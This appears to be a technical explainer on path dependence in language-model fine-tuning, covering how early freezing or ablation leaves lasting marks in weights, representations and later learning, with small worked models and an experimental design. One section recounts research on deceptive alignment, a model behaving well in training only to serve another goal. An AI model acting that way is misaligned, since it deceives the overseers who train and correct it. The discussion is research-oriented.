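# Path dependence in fine-tuning: how early changes inside a model affect later training and internal representations

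## What path dependence in fine-tuning means

Fine-tuning is path dependent when its outcome depends on the order and timing of earlier events, and not only on the data and objective it ended with. Two copies of a language model may finish on the same examples with the same settings and still differ because of something that happened to one of them near the start. This matters most to people who deliberately change a model early in fine-tuning, by freezing a layer or blocking a signal inside it, and want to know whether the effect lasts after the change is removed. Some early changes persist, later training reverses others, and a few stop affecting the model's answers but can still be measured inside it.

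### How a language model trains

A language model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. To do this, it processes the text through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token is represented by a long list of numbers called activations, which together form the model's internal representation of the text. Each layer computes an update from the activations and adds it to them. Attention heads in the layers carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the model can, for example, link a pronoun to the name it refers to.

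A token's activations can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where some directions track a recognisable property. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a small open model, Llama-3.2-1B, on six sets of facts about people with invented names, one set after another. When they averaged the activations for each set, the six averages fell along a line in the order of training. A linear probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input, distinguished names in the first set from names in the last more than 90% of the time.

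A component is a part of the network that a researcher can pick out and alter, such as a layer, a head, a weight matrix or a direction. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for instance by subtracting the part of the activations that lies along a direction. Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations to strengthen or weaken a behaviour.

Training adjusts the weights. The loss is a number that measures how badly the model did on a batch of examples, and the gradient gives the slope of the loss with respect to every weight. A gradient step moves all the weights a little way downhill:

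$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size, or learning rate. Optimisers such as Adam also keep running averages of past gradients, called the optimiser state, and use them to compute each step.

Pretraining repeats this step over a very large body of text and gives the model its general knowledge. Fine-tuning continues from the pretrained weights on a smaller, chosen dataset. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning on example answers. They often follow it with preference optimisation, in which the model learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better, or reinforcement learning, in which it learns from scores.

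The formula already gives a reason to expect order to matter. Suppose a model takes one step on batch A and one on batch B. Write $g_A$ and $g_B$ for the two gradients at the starting weights, and $H_A$ and $H_B$ for the matrices of second derivatives, which record how each gradient changes as the weights move. After the step on A the model stands somewhere new, and the gradient of B there is roughly $g_B - \eta H_B g_A$. Going through B first shifts the gradient of A in the corresponding way. Subtracting one end point from the other leaves

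$$\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} \approx \eta^2 (H_B g_A - H_A g_B)$$

which is small but rarely zero. Sweeney (2026), in *Commutator Memory*, used this term to work out which of two trained models had come from which order, and got it right in 92% of cases across four language models, where guessing would manage 50%. Those models had taken a single step on each source. The trace decays as training goes on, so the existence of an order effect settles very little by itself. What matters is how much of it is left later, and where.

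### Two runs that part and rejoin

In a simple test of path dependence, an experimenter makes two copies of a pretrained model and trains both for 1,100 steps on the same batches in the same order. For the first 100 steps, the experimenter makes an early intervention in only one copy by holding the output of one attention head at zero. At step 100 the experimenter switches the head back on, which is called the release, and both copies go through 1,000 steps of ordinary training. If they still differ at the end by more than chance would produce, the result depended on the path, and the remaining difference is called a lasting mark. A lasting mark is always defined relative to a matched control run and a stated amount of ordinary training since the release.

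Each step computes new weights from the current weights, the optimiser state and the next batch, so any effect of the missing head on later training must come through the weights or optimiser state at step 100. The next 1,000 steps then preserve that effect, amplify it or erase it. The final weights of the runs will almost never match exactly, and *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) found that changing a single weight early in training can be enough to make otherwise identical runs diverge. Finding that the weights differ is therefore not very informative.

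### Three kinds of lasting mark

Earlier training can leave a mark on a model's behaviour, such as its accuracy, its tone, or how often it refuses requests. It can also leave a mark on the model's internal representation, meaning the activations that the same input produces, or on how fast or in what direction the model changes when someone trains it again. In practice, these effects don't always occur together, so a test for one can miss the others.

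Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of small image networks on handwritten digits, starting both networks in each pair from the same weights. One network learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned them in the reverse order. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same batches in the same sequence. In 16 of 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Their representations still differed by 0.139 on a scale based on CKA, a measure of how similarly two networks represent the same inputs, where zero means perfect agreement. In a longer experiment with five pairs, the difference was 0.190 after 50,000 shared steps.

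New classifiers trained on 500 labelled examples per digit did equally well with either network's activations, so both networks held the same information in different arrangements. Their behaviour did not match exactly, though, and they still disagreed on about 3% of individual images.

A simple example shows how two networks can produce the same output with different internal activations. If a network multiplies its input by a matrix $W_1$ and then by $W_2$, we can replace them with $MW_1$ and $W_2M^{-1}$ for any invertible matrix $M$. $M$ and $M^{-1}$ cancel, so the output stays the same, but the activations in the middle are multiplied by $M$. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2025) studies linear networks like this one and finds that the choice among equivalent solutions affects how easily a probe can decode the activations and how well the network tolerates noise.

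Earlier training can also leave a mark on how a model responds to further training, which can be even harder to detect because tests of the finished model's answers won't reveal it. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, copied a partly pretrained one-billion-parameter model and gave each copy a different last 500 million tokens of pretraining. All copies then had the same supervised fine-tuning. After this, the copy trained on safety text and the copy trained on ordinary web text scored within about a point of each other on refusals, instruction following and general ability. Both then went through identical preference optimisation, and their refusal rates on harmful requests fell by 24.0 percentage points for the safety copy and 32.2 for the web copy. The copies therefore already differed before preference optimisation, but the difference didn't show in their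 behaviour until then, at least on the tests that Lu and colleagues ran.

Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *When does a network's training history predict its future learning*, created a pure case of this by hand. In a network of rectified linear units (units that pass positive signals and block negative ones), they multiplied the weights going into some units by a factor $\gamma$ and divided the weights coming out by the same factor. The two changes cancel, so the network computes the same function as before. But the gradient on the incoming weights depends on the size of the outgoing ones. With $\gamma = 1/8$, the incoming weights are eight times smaller and their gradients eight times larger, so one step changes them 64 times as much relative to their size. The rescaled networks learned a new task differently, and stronger rescaling had a larger effect.

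Such marks can also be short-lived. In the same study, Hofmann and Mäder reset the least active units of some networks to random values. Brief training on a new task showed a clear effect immediately after the reset, but none 100 or 200 steps later. A small effect reappeared at 300 steps, which they could not explain.

Path dependence could also appear in a model's behaviour but not in its representations, though this is rarer. Two models that differ only in their last set of weights, which turns activations into token probabilities, have identical activations up to that point but still give different answers.

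### Seeds, forgetting and longer training

Some writers use "path dependence" more broadly. Robert Kirk's essay *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning* applies it to any training process whose result varies with the random seed, the number that determines a run's random choices. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) explains that in fine-tuning, the seed affects the order of the batches and the starting values of parameters. Kirk argued, in what he called speculation, that fine-tuning large models is probably path dependent in this sense. Fine-tuned copies of BERT, an older language model, often have a loss barrier between them (a rise in loss on the straight line from one set of weights to the other), while copies of the longer-trained RoBERTa do not. Kirk reasoned that large models of the time were more like BERT because their training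 also stopped well short of convergence.

Sensitivity to seeds, meaning that repeated runs give different results, is not the same as a lasting mark from an early intervention. An intervention leaves such a mark only if it shifts the results by more than the variation between seeds, and a process can vary widely while showing no consistent trace of any particular early event. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That 7.7-point range exceeded every effect of data or training recipe they had measured. They estimated that confirming even the largest of those effects, 6.3 points, would have taken about 11 seeds for each version. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports similar variation in safety scores, with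 a case where the same model, data and settings could yield a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed.

In Mutlu's experiment, each pair of networks started from the same weights, but no comparison repeated the same task order with the early data shuffled differently. The score of 0.139 shows that the early phase had a lasting effect, but not how much of that effect came from the task order and how much any early disturbance would have caused.

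Forgetting can also produce a difference that looks like path dependence. A network that learns A and then B tends to lose some of A, so comparing it with one that learned B and then A mostly shows which task came last. Mutlu added the shared final phase for this reason. The 1,000 common steps in the example with the silenced head serve the same purpose.

An apparent effect of training order may also come from the amount of training. Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, compared two preference-tuning runs that ended at the same value of β, a setting that balances fitting the preferences against staying close to the original model. One run used β = 0.01 for 200 steps. The other used 0.02 for 200 steps and then 0.01 for another 200. Across five seeds, the second run did worse on logic questions, with an average margin in favour of the correct answer of −0.12, against +0.29 for the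 first. Pollanen attributes the loss to the early exposure to β = 0.02 and considers it more striking because the worse run had twice as many steps. But the extra preference tuning might itself have caused the loss. Without a run of 400 steps at 0.01 to separate the two explanations, the result is suggestive at best.

### The claims of 2022

Much of the current vocabulary goes back to 2022, when the AI safety researchers Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger tried to spell out what high and low path dependence would each involve. They wrote about training in general, and in terms of circuits, meaning groups of components that together perform some part of a task. Their two extremes look like this:

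| | High path dependence | Low path dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits that form early | Largely determine the final model | Their order of appearance makes no difference |
| Repeated runs | Form different circuits, depending on small details | End up alike |
| Late training | Leaves the model's broad properties in place | Often changes them drastically |
| Fate of early circuits | They survive and keep their role | Better circuits frequently displace them |
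| Predicting the result | Requires following training stage by stage | A general rule, such as a preference for simple solutions, is enough |

Another question is whether models fall into a few distinct types, and whether those types are stable. If they are, the effect of a weak early intervention should fade almost completely, while a strong enough one should move the model into another type, where it would stay.

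Their interest came from a worry about deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well in training only because doing so serves some other goal. Hubinger said in the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that such a model and a sincerely well-behaved one look the same throughout training, so the question is which one training tends to produce. If path dependence is high, a developer could inspect a model halfway through training, while it was still simple enough to understand, and expect both the findings and any corrections to last. But a second laboratory could not count on getting the same result without copying the first one's procedure very closely. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence, but said that both high and low were real possibilities and that there were others.

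Hebbar and Hubinger grouped their claims because they suspected the properties go together, but they said they had no proof of this and that each could vary separately. Their caution looks justified, since early training can have a lasting effect that shows up on some tests but not others. Tice and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, found that adding favourable writing about AI to the pretraining data made models better behaved, and that the gain survived later training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested a related intervention on a larger scale, inserting 340 million tokens of stories about well-behaved or badly behaved AI between pretraining and reasoning training. After reasoning training, the models still ranked in the expected order on multiple-choice questions close to those stories, but showed no significant difference on tests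 where they acted as agents.

Someone running the experiment with the silenced head needs to decide what evidence would show that the early intervention caused a particular kind of change in the model, and that the change remains after a given amount of ordinary training. Whether fine-tuning is path dependent in general is too broad a question for them to answer.

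## Why an early change can last, and why it can fade

What becomes of the difference that an early intervention leaves behind depends mainly on the shape of the loss around it. Suppose two copies of a model have nearly finished training on the same data and have ended close together, and let $\Delta$ be the difference between their weights. If the steps are very small, then

$$\dot{\Delta} \approx -H\Delta$$

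where the dot stands for the rate of change over training time and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The part of $\Delta$ that lies along a direction with curvature $c$ shrinks like $e^{-ct}$. Differences along steep directions vanish quickly, and differences along nearly flat ones can outlast the run. Along an exactly flat direction there is no gradient to remove them at all.

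Flat directions are common in neural networks because many settings of the weights compute the same function. Two models small enough to solve by hand show how an intervention can push a network along a flat direction. The mathematics is simplest for gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small. Time $t$ corresponds to the step size multiplied by the number of steps.

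### Two weights and one target

Take a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output, and no nonlinearity. It multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$, and training should make the product equal 4:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 w_2 - 4)^2$$

Write $r = w_1w_2 - 4$ for the error. Gradient flow moves the weights according to

$$\dot{w}_1 = -r\,w_2, \qquad \dot{w}_2 = -r\,w_1$$

Now let $D = w_1^2 - w_2^2$ be the imbalance between the two weights. Its rate of change is

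$$\dot{D} = 2w_1\dot{w}_1 - 2w_2\dot{w}_2 = -2r\,w_1w_2 + 2r\,w_1w_2 = 0$$

so the imbalance stays constant for as long as both weights train. A run that starts at (1, 1) has $D = 0$, keeps its weights equal and ends at (2, 2).

Suppose the experimenter instead freezes $w_1$ at 1 for a while, so only $w_2$ grows and the imbalance $D$ falls. If the experimenter releases $w_1$ when $w_2$ reaches 2, $D$ is $1 - 4 = -3$, and ordinary training can't change it afterwards. Training then ends where $w_1w_2 = 4$ and $w_2^2 - w_1^2 = 3$, near (1.67, 2.40). If $w_1$ stays frozen until the fit is complete, the weights are at (1, 4) on release, and neither moves again because the error is zero.

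| Treatment of $w_1$ | Imbalance $D$ | End point | Output for input 1 | $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never frozen | 0 | (2, 2) | 4 | 8 |
| Frozen until $w_2 = 2$ | −3 | (1.67, 2.40) | 4 | 8.5 |
| Frozen until the fit is complete | −15 | (1, 4) | 4 | 17 |

All three networks compute the same function, so no test of their answers can tell them apart. Their internal representations differ, since the hidden unit's activation for an input of 1 is $w_1$. They also learn differently from here on. If the target changes from 4 to some new value $y$, the product $p = w_1w_2$ moves at the rate

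$$\dot{p} = -(p - y)(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$$

and the last column of the table gives the initial speed for a target one unit higher. The network with the longest freeze starts out more than twice as fast as the one with no freeze.

Freezing $w_1$ has an effect only while the network still has something to learn, because it works by changing which weight the gradient updates. Once the network has reached (2, 2), the gradient is zero, so freezing $w_1$ does nothing. Head-first training, where a developer trains a new output layer before unfreezing the rest of the network, is a common practical version of early freezing.

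### Balanced layers in real networks

Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, extended this result to much larger networks with linear or rectified linear units. They proved that, for every hidden unit, the sum of the squared incoming weights minus the sum of the squared outgoing weights stays constant under gradient flow. Summing over a layer gives the same law for neighbouring weight matrices. This explains why layers that start with small weights usually end up with similar sizes. It also means that gradient flow does not correct an existing imbalance. Hofmann and Mäder created such imbalances deliberately by rescaling the weights around individual units, but an ordinary freeze can produce one as a side effect.

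*Transformative or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) extended the analysis to attention. The product of two matrices, the query matrix $Q$ and the key matrix $K$, determines which tokens an attention head draws on. Only this product affects the output, so $Q$ and $K$ correspond to $w_1$ and $w_2$, and gradient flow keeps $QQ^\top - KK^\top$ constant within each head. The same conservation law applies to the value and output matrices, which determine what information the head carries. Freezing a head's query matrix for 100 steps while its key matrix trains therefore changes a quantity that gradient flow won't restore.

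Imbalance also affects where a network stores what it learns. In *From Lazy to Rich*, Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024) found exact solutions for how two-layer linear networks train from a family of imbalanced starting points. When the layers were balanced, both took on the structure of the task. When the imbalance was large, the layer with smaller weights held the task's structure, while the other layer stayed generic. Adding noise to the inputs was equally harmful at every level of imbalance, but adding noise to the weights hurt imbalanced networks more. The two-weight model behaves the same way, since small random changes to both weights raise its expected loss in proportion to $w_1^2 + w_2^2$.

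Dominé and colleagues also adjusted the relative size of the layers' weights in pretrained networks by hand before fine-tuning them on new data. Fine-tuning converged faster and worked better as they made the output layer's weights larger relative to the input layer's. They did not test this in practical models, and they expect nonlinear networks to behave differently in some ways. The result is therefore stronger evidence that imbalance changes later learning than it is for any particular way of setting the weights.

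### What wears the imbalance away

Real training has weight decay, finite steps, noisy batches and an adaptive optimiser, and each affects the imbalance.

Weight decay is a small pull of every weight towards zero. At strength $\lambda$ it adds $-\lambda w_1$ and $-\lambda w_2$ to the two equations of motion. The loss terms cancel as before, which leaves

$$\dot{D} = -2\lambda D, \qquad D(t) = D(0)\,e^{-2\lambda t}$$

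*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves the same decay for a broad class of networks built from multiplied arrays of weights. How quickly the imbalance fades depends on the learning rate. After $k$ steps of size $\eta$ with weight decay $\lambda$, the remaining share is about $e^{-2\lambda\eta k}$. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, a fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps removes 0.2% of the imbalance, and removing half would take about 350,000 steps. A pretraining run of 100,000 steps at $3 \times 10^{-4}$ would leave only about 0.25% of it. On these figures, weight decay can remove nearly all of an early imbalance during pretraining but very little of one created during fine-tuning.

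Weight decay can also push attention's matrix products towards low rank, meaning that they use fewer independent directions, and this can change the function as well as the imbalance. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (2024) shows that penalising the sizes of two multiplied matrices soon becomes equivalent to a penalty that favours a low-rank product. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), however, the default strength of 0.1 left the attention products near full rank, and cutting the rank of the query-key product roughly in half took a strength of 1.0.

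Finite steps also shrink the imbalance. Applying one gradient step of size $\eta$ to both weights gives, exactly,

$$D_{\text{new}} = (1 - \eta^2 r^2)\,D$$

so the loss of imbalance depends on the remaining error and stops when the error reaches zero. For the run released at (1, 2), a step size of 0.01 removes only about 0.3% of the imbalance by the end of training. Marcotte and colleagues proved a general bound of this kind for stochastic gradient descent. They then tracked the drift in an image network, and in the query and key matrices of a small transformer. In both cases it grew with the square of the step size.

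Large steps can do much more. At a solution of the two-weight problem, the curvature in the steepest direction is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. Gradient descent is stable there only if this is below $2/\eta$. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2025) proves that in linear networks the balanced solution is the flattest of all, so imbalanced solutions are the ones at risk. Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis*, worked out what happens at the limit. The weights oscillate across the steep direction, the oscillation reduces the imbalance, and the reduction stops once the solution is flat enough. For a target $y$, the surviving imbalance satisfies

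$$|D| \le 2\sqrt{\frac{1}{\eta^2} - y^2}$$

With $y = 4$ and a step size of 0.2, the bound is 6. The imbalance of 3 from the shorter freeze is below this bound and can survive. The imbalance of 15 is too large to last, because the smallest disturbance would push the network away from (1, 4). In three runs with a target of 1, Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis found that the final imbalance was right at the bound. Large steps therefore remove the part of a mark that makes the network too sharp and can leave the rest.

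Batch noise keeps the error from settling at zero. Suppose the target varies randomly from batch to batch around 4, with a standard deviation of 1. The formula for a single step still holds, but $r^2$ averages about 1 even after the fit is complete. At a step size of 0.01, half the imbalance is gone after roughly 6,900 steps. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) reaches the same conclusion for a similar two-factor problem, where training on random batches drives the weights to exact balance. When noise is added directly to the weights instead, the imbalance drifts without limit. *Neural Mechanics* (2020) combines weight decay, finite steps and batch noise in one set of equations, which match the measured training of VGG-16, a standard image network, almost perfectly.

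Adam, the optimiser most often used for language models, breaks the conservation law in a different way, because it rescales each weight's gradient separately. Marcotte and colleagues studied a simplified version with no running averages, which also leaves out any effect of early training that the optimiser state might carry. In this version every weight moves at the same constant speed, and the two-weight model conserves $|w_1| - |w_2|$ instead. The run released at (1, 2) ends near (1.56, 2.56). For wider linear networks and for attention layers, their numerical search found no conserved quantity. Early changes can still last under Adam, because the flat directions are still flat and a run still stops wherever it first fits the data, but no simple formula gives that point in advance.

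### Removing a feature while training continues

Freezing a component stops it from learning. Ablating it also removes what it was already contributing, which raises the loss, and training can then lower the loss by changing the rest of the network. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) analysed this case in a two-layer linear model in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire.

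The inputs are several core features $x_c$ and one unwanted feature $x_u$, such as an applicant's gender in a system that screens CVs. The hidden layer computes $z = Wx$, and a readout vector $w$ turns $z$ into a prediction. Training has already found the best coefficients, $\beta_c$ for the core features and $\beta_u$ for the unwanted one. The unwanted feature has its own hidden direction $a$. The experimenter then inserts a projection $P = I - aa^\top$, which removes everything along $a$ before the readout. The projection stays in place while training continues, so the prediction becomes $\hat{y} = w^\top P W x$.

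Let $g$ be the average of the prediction error multiplied by the inputs. Gradient flow now gives

$$\dot{w} = -PWg, \qquad \dot{W} = -(Pw)\,g^\top$$

Because $a^\top P = 0$, both right-hand sides have no component along the ablated direction. The feature's old route, from $x_u$ through direction $a$ to the readout, therefore gets no gradient and stays unchanged.

Elsewhere the network begins to rebuild the feature at once. The column of $W$ that carries the unwanted feature changes at the rate

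$$\dot{W}_u = -(Pw)\,g_u$$

and neither factor is small. $Pw$ is the part of the readout that still reads the core features, so the ablation has to leave it alone. $g_u$ was zero before the ablation, because the model was fully trained. Immediately afterwards, if the feature is uncorrelated with the others, $g_u$ equals $-\beta_u$. A single step of size $\eta$ then restores $\eta\|Pw\|^2\beta_u$ of the lost coefficient. The new route runs along $Pw$, so the unwanted feature now shares a direction with the core features. A poorly aimed ablation, which lets some of the feature through, changes the starting point of the rebuild but has only a slight effect on its speed.

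If the core features partly predict the unwanted one, the model can also recover by relying more on them. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the unwanted feature and its best predictor among the core features. Fel and colleagues simplify by treating the readout as fixed, so that one constant, $\mu = \|Pw\|^2$, sets the speed of all learning. The share of the original reliance on the feature that the model has regained by time $t$ is then

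$$R(t) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(e^{-\mu(1+\rho)t} + e^{-\mu(1-\rho)t}\right)$$

One of the exponentials decays quickly. During that phase the model rebuilds the feature and leans on its substitute at the same time. The other decays slowly, as the model shifts weight from the substitute back to the feature. The weight on the substitute peaks in between, at

$$t_{\text{stop}} = \frac{1}{2\mu\rho}\ln\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}$$

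With $\rho = 0.9$ and $\mu = 1$, $t_{\text{stop}}$ is $\ln(19)/1.8$, or about 1.64. By then the model has regained 55% of its reliance on the feature, and the loss exceeds its minimum by $(1-\rho^2)(1-R)^2$, or 3.8%, of the increase caused by the ablation. Reaching 95% reliance takes until about $t = 23$, fourteen times as long. A run that ends near $t_{\text{stop}}$ therefore recovers nearly all of its performance but about half of its old reliance on the feature.

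This window exists only if there is a good substitute. With an uncorrelated feature, a model that recovered the same 96% of the loss would regain 81% of its reliance. Fel and colleagues conclude that such interventions suit fine-tuning better than pretraining, because fine-tuning runs are short enough to end inside the window. Their simplification is close to the worst case for stopping early, since the full model learns core features somewhat faster than the rebuilt one. With a logistic loss there is no exact formula, but simulations show the same two phases. A practitioner would still have to measure where the window falls, because nobody knows $\mu$ for a real model in advance.

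### Lifting the projection

This model keeps the projection on throughout, whereas ending an early intervention would remove it. The deduction below is based on the equations above and is not one of the paper's results.

The old route received no gradient while the projection was on, so it still carries the full coefficient $\beta_u$. Removing the projection adds this back to whatever reliance the model has rebuilt, so a model that had regained 55% of its original reliance jumps to 155%. It also keeps the extra weight on the substitute. The table gives figures for $\rho = 0.9$ and $\mu = 1$, with reliance and extra weight as a share of $\beta_u$ and excess loss as a share of the original jump.

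| Time of release | Reliance before | Extra weight on substitute | Excess loss before | Reliance after | Excess loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 1.64 | 55% | 40% | 3.8% | 155% | 87% |
| 23 | 95% | 5% | 0.05% | 195% | 99% |
| After full recovery | 100% | 0% | 0% | 200% | 100% |

An experimenter who tested the model immediately after release would therefore find it relying on the feature more than before the ablation, the opposite of the intended effect. Most of this extra reliance lies along the steep direction of the loss, so ordinary training removes it quickly. For a release at $t = 1.64$, about 8 percentage points of extra reliance remain after this fast phase and then decline slowly.

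The model eventually computes its original function again, but its hidden layer doesn't return to its original arrangement. Without a projection, gradient flow in this network keeps the matrix $WW^\top - ww^\top$, the counterpart of the imbalance $D$, constant. While the projection is on, rebuilding changes the matrix entries that link direction $a$ to the other directions, and gradient flow doesn't change them back after the projection is removed. The unwanted feature ends up split between its old route and the new one.

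The attention head held at zero for 100 steps is in a similar position. While its output is off, its weights receive no gradient from the loss, and the rest of the model adapts to its absence. Switching the head back on restores its old contribution, which the model may already have replaced. If so, a dip in performance just after release comes from having both the contribution and its replacement, and is little evidence of whether any effect will last.

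### When one feature leaves little for another to learn

An ablated feature grows back because using it still reduces the training loss. If a substitute can fully replace it, that benefit disappears. In the ablation model, the slow rate is $\mu(1-\rho)$, which falls to zero as the substitute becomes perfect. With a perfect substitute, the model regains half of its reliance on the feature and stays there.

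*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name "gradient starvation" for this kind of competition. In its main example, every image in a class contains one feature and only some contain another. The network learns the common feature first, then learns the rarer one more slowly because little gradient is left. In a test with photographs, a network trained with all the dogs brightened and all the cats darkened classified by brightness alone.

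The cause is the loss function. With the usual logistic loss, an example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to $1/(1 + e^m)$, where $m$ is the margin by which the model favours the right answer. This factor is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.0067 at a margin of 5, about 75 times smaller, whichever feature produced the margin. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), a small shift in a two-dimensional dataset let a network separate the classes by horizontal position alone. The network then ignored vertical position, which it had used before the shift. Logistic gradients never reach exactly zero, so a feature starved of gradient can still grow, but it may take far longer than the training run lasts.

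An early intervention can decide which competitor wins. Suppose a model's output is $a + b$, where two pathways supply the parts $a$ and $b$, and the target is 1. Each part is the product of two equal weights and starts at 0.01. Gradient flow gives

$$\dot{a} = 2a(1 - a - b), \qquad \dot{b} = 2b(1 - a - b)$$

Both parts grow by the same percentage at every moment, so their ratio stays constant, and without intervention each ends at 0.5. If we block $b$ until $a$ reaches 0.1, when the model has fitted only about a tenth of the target, the ratio of $a$ to $b$ at release is 10 to 1, and the final split is 0.91 to 0.09. If we start the block only after both parts have reached 0.45, the most uneven split possible is 0.55 to 0.45.

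The effect is stronger in deeper pathways. The same early block gives a split of 55 to 45 when each pathway has one weight, and 98 to 2 when each has three. The split is wider because in deeper pathways the larger part also grows faster in percentage terms.

In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) trained a network with two four-layer pathways and stopped one of them from learning for 150 epochs (passes through the data). When the block started at epoch 0, the other pathway learned every feature. When it started at epoch 400, the block affected only the features the network had not yet learned, and at epoch 750 it had a negligible effect. The network as a whole learned the same function each time. In another run, they blocked one pathway early and permanently removed one feature from the other. The blocked pathway then learned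 only that feature, which fits the idea that competition rather than damage had held it back. They saw similar effects in networks with nonlinear units.

Kleinman and colleagues also found a condition under which the effects of early training disappear. They trained three-layer linear networks to fill in missing entries of a 100-by-100 table, then switched to a simpler table for another 30,000 epochs. With 2,000 known entries, long training on the first table permanently worsened predictions for the second. With 3,000 or 4,000, it made no difference, because the extra entries ruled out the alternative solutions that the early training had favoured. More training on the same data would not have done this, so the amount of information in later data can matter more than the number of later steps.

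### Where the small models break down

The conservation laws rely on exact symmetries that large language models only partly have. The law for individual hidden units holds only if the activation function scales in proportion to its input, as linear and rectified linear units do. Most current language models use smooth activations that don't scale this way. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives a formula for how far the law fails when the activation lacks this property. Marcotte and colleagues also leave out normalisation layers, which nearly every transformer has. The query-key law should hold more closely because it depends on a product of matrices rather than an activation, but models that normalise their queries and keys before multiplying them lose that symmetry too.

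The ablation model makes strong assumptions about the unwanted feature. It gives the feature its own hidden direction to imitate the effect of pretraining. Fel and colleagues point out that a two-layer linear network trained from small weights towards a single output would instead squeeze all its inputs into one direction. Ablating that direction would also remove the core features. In a real model, a feature may be spread over many directions or mixed with others, and layers on both sides of the ablation can adapt. The claim that the old route stays frozen applies only to weights that affect the output solely through the ablated part.

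The model also starts from a network already trained to low loss, whereas fine-tuning starts with high loss on the new data. Early in fine-tuning, the control run is changing the component that the intervention has switched off. When the intervention ends, that component returns in its pretrained state, but the rest of the network has changed. Whether this produces the double counting described above depends on whether fine-tuning would have strengthened the component, weakened it or left it unchanged.

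Nonlinear networks can also preserve the effects of an early change in ways that neither small model can. In the two-weight model, all the solutions with positive weights lie on one continuous curve, and a run can move to any point on it without getting stuck. A large network can have separate basins, where a basin is a region in which any two models can be joined by a straight line without a rise in loss. An early change that pushes a run into another basin can last even if no direction there is flat. Early in training, the loss also curves downwards in some directions. In the formula $\dot{\Delta} \approx -H\Delta$, negative curvature makes a difference grow exponentially, which may be why Kwok and colleagues could make otherwise identical runs diverge by changing one weight. A lasting difference that arises this way may have little to do with the component that the experimenter chose.

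## Setting up the experiment with branched training runs

Branched runs help to separate the effect of changing a chosen component from the effect of any early disturbance. They start from one shared checkpoint and differ in one controlled respect. The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a starting checkpoint. In fine-tuning this is usually the pretrained model.
2. Train it to step $t$ and save everything the next step depends on: the weights, the optimiser state, the position in the learning-rate schedule and in the data, and the state of the random-number generator.
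3. Load two copies and change one of them.
4. Train both on identical batches. If the change is temporary, release it at a step fixed in advance.
5. Compare the two at a fixed end point.
6. Repeat for other values of $t$, other sizes of change and other seeds.

It is easy to get the second step wrong by copying the weights but letting one branch start with fresh running averages in the Adam optimizer, which adds a second, unintended intervention. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) took ten checkpoints from the pretraining of a 77-million-parameter language model and changed either the weights or one of Adam's two running averages by 0.001% of its size. They then trained the original and the altered copy on the same batches. After 200 steps, changes to the running averages had pushed the copies' updates apart about as far as changes to the weights had.

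Two runs given identical batches can still differ because GPUs can add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that one-billion-parameter runs with the same seed, code and settings were not bit-identical and diverged. Most training software has a deterministic mode that prevents this but slows training. The simplest check is to train two unchanged copies and confirm that they finish with exactly the same weights.

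### From different data orders to a single change

The design comes from Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues' 2019 paper, *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They trained an image network to step $k$, made two copies, and finished training each copy with its own random data order and image distortions. They then measured the error at 30 points along the straight line between the two sets of final weights. If the error rose by less than 2 percentage points, they called the network stable at step $k$. Each result averages the nine combinations of three starting points and three data orders.

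Only the smallest network was stable from the start. When two copies of any other network split at initialisation, a network with weights partway between theirs did no better than guessing. But these networks became stable early, after 1.5% of training for VGG-16, 3% for the small image network ResNet-20, 16% for Inception-v3 and 20% for ResNet-50. From then on, the data order no longer affected which basin a network ended in.

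*Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020) used the same design, with a "parent" run and its "children", and also compared the children's outputs. In both studies, the copies saw different batches at every step after the split, which kept introducing new differences between them. That works for studying ordinary training noise, but it can't isolate the effect of a single event.

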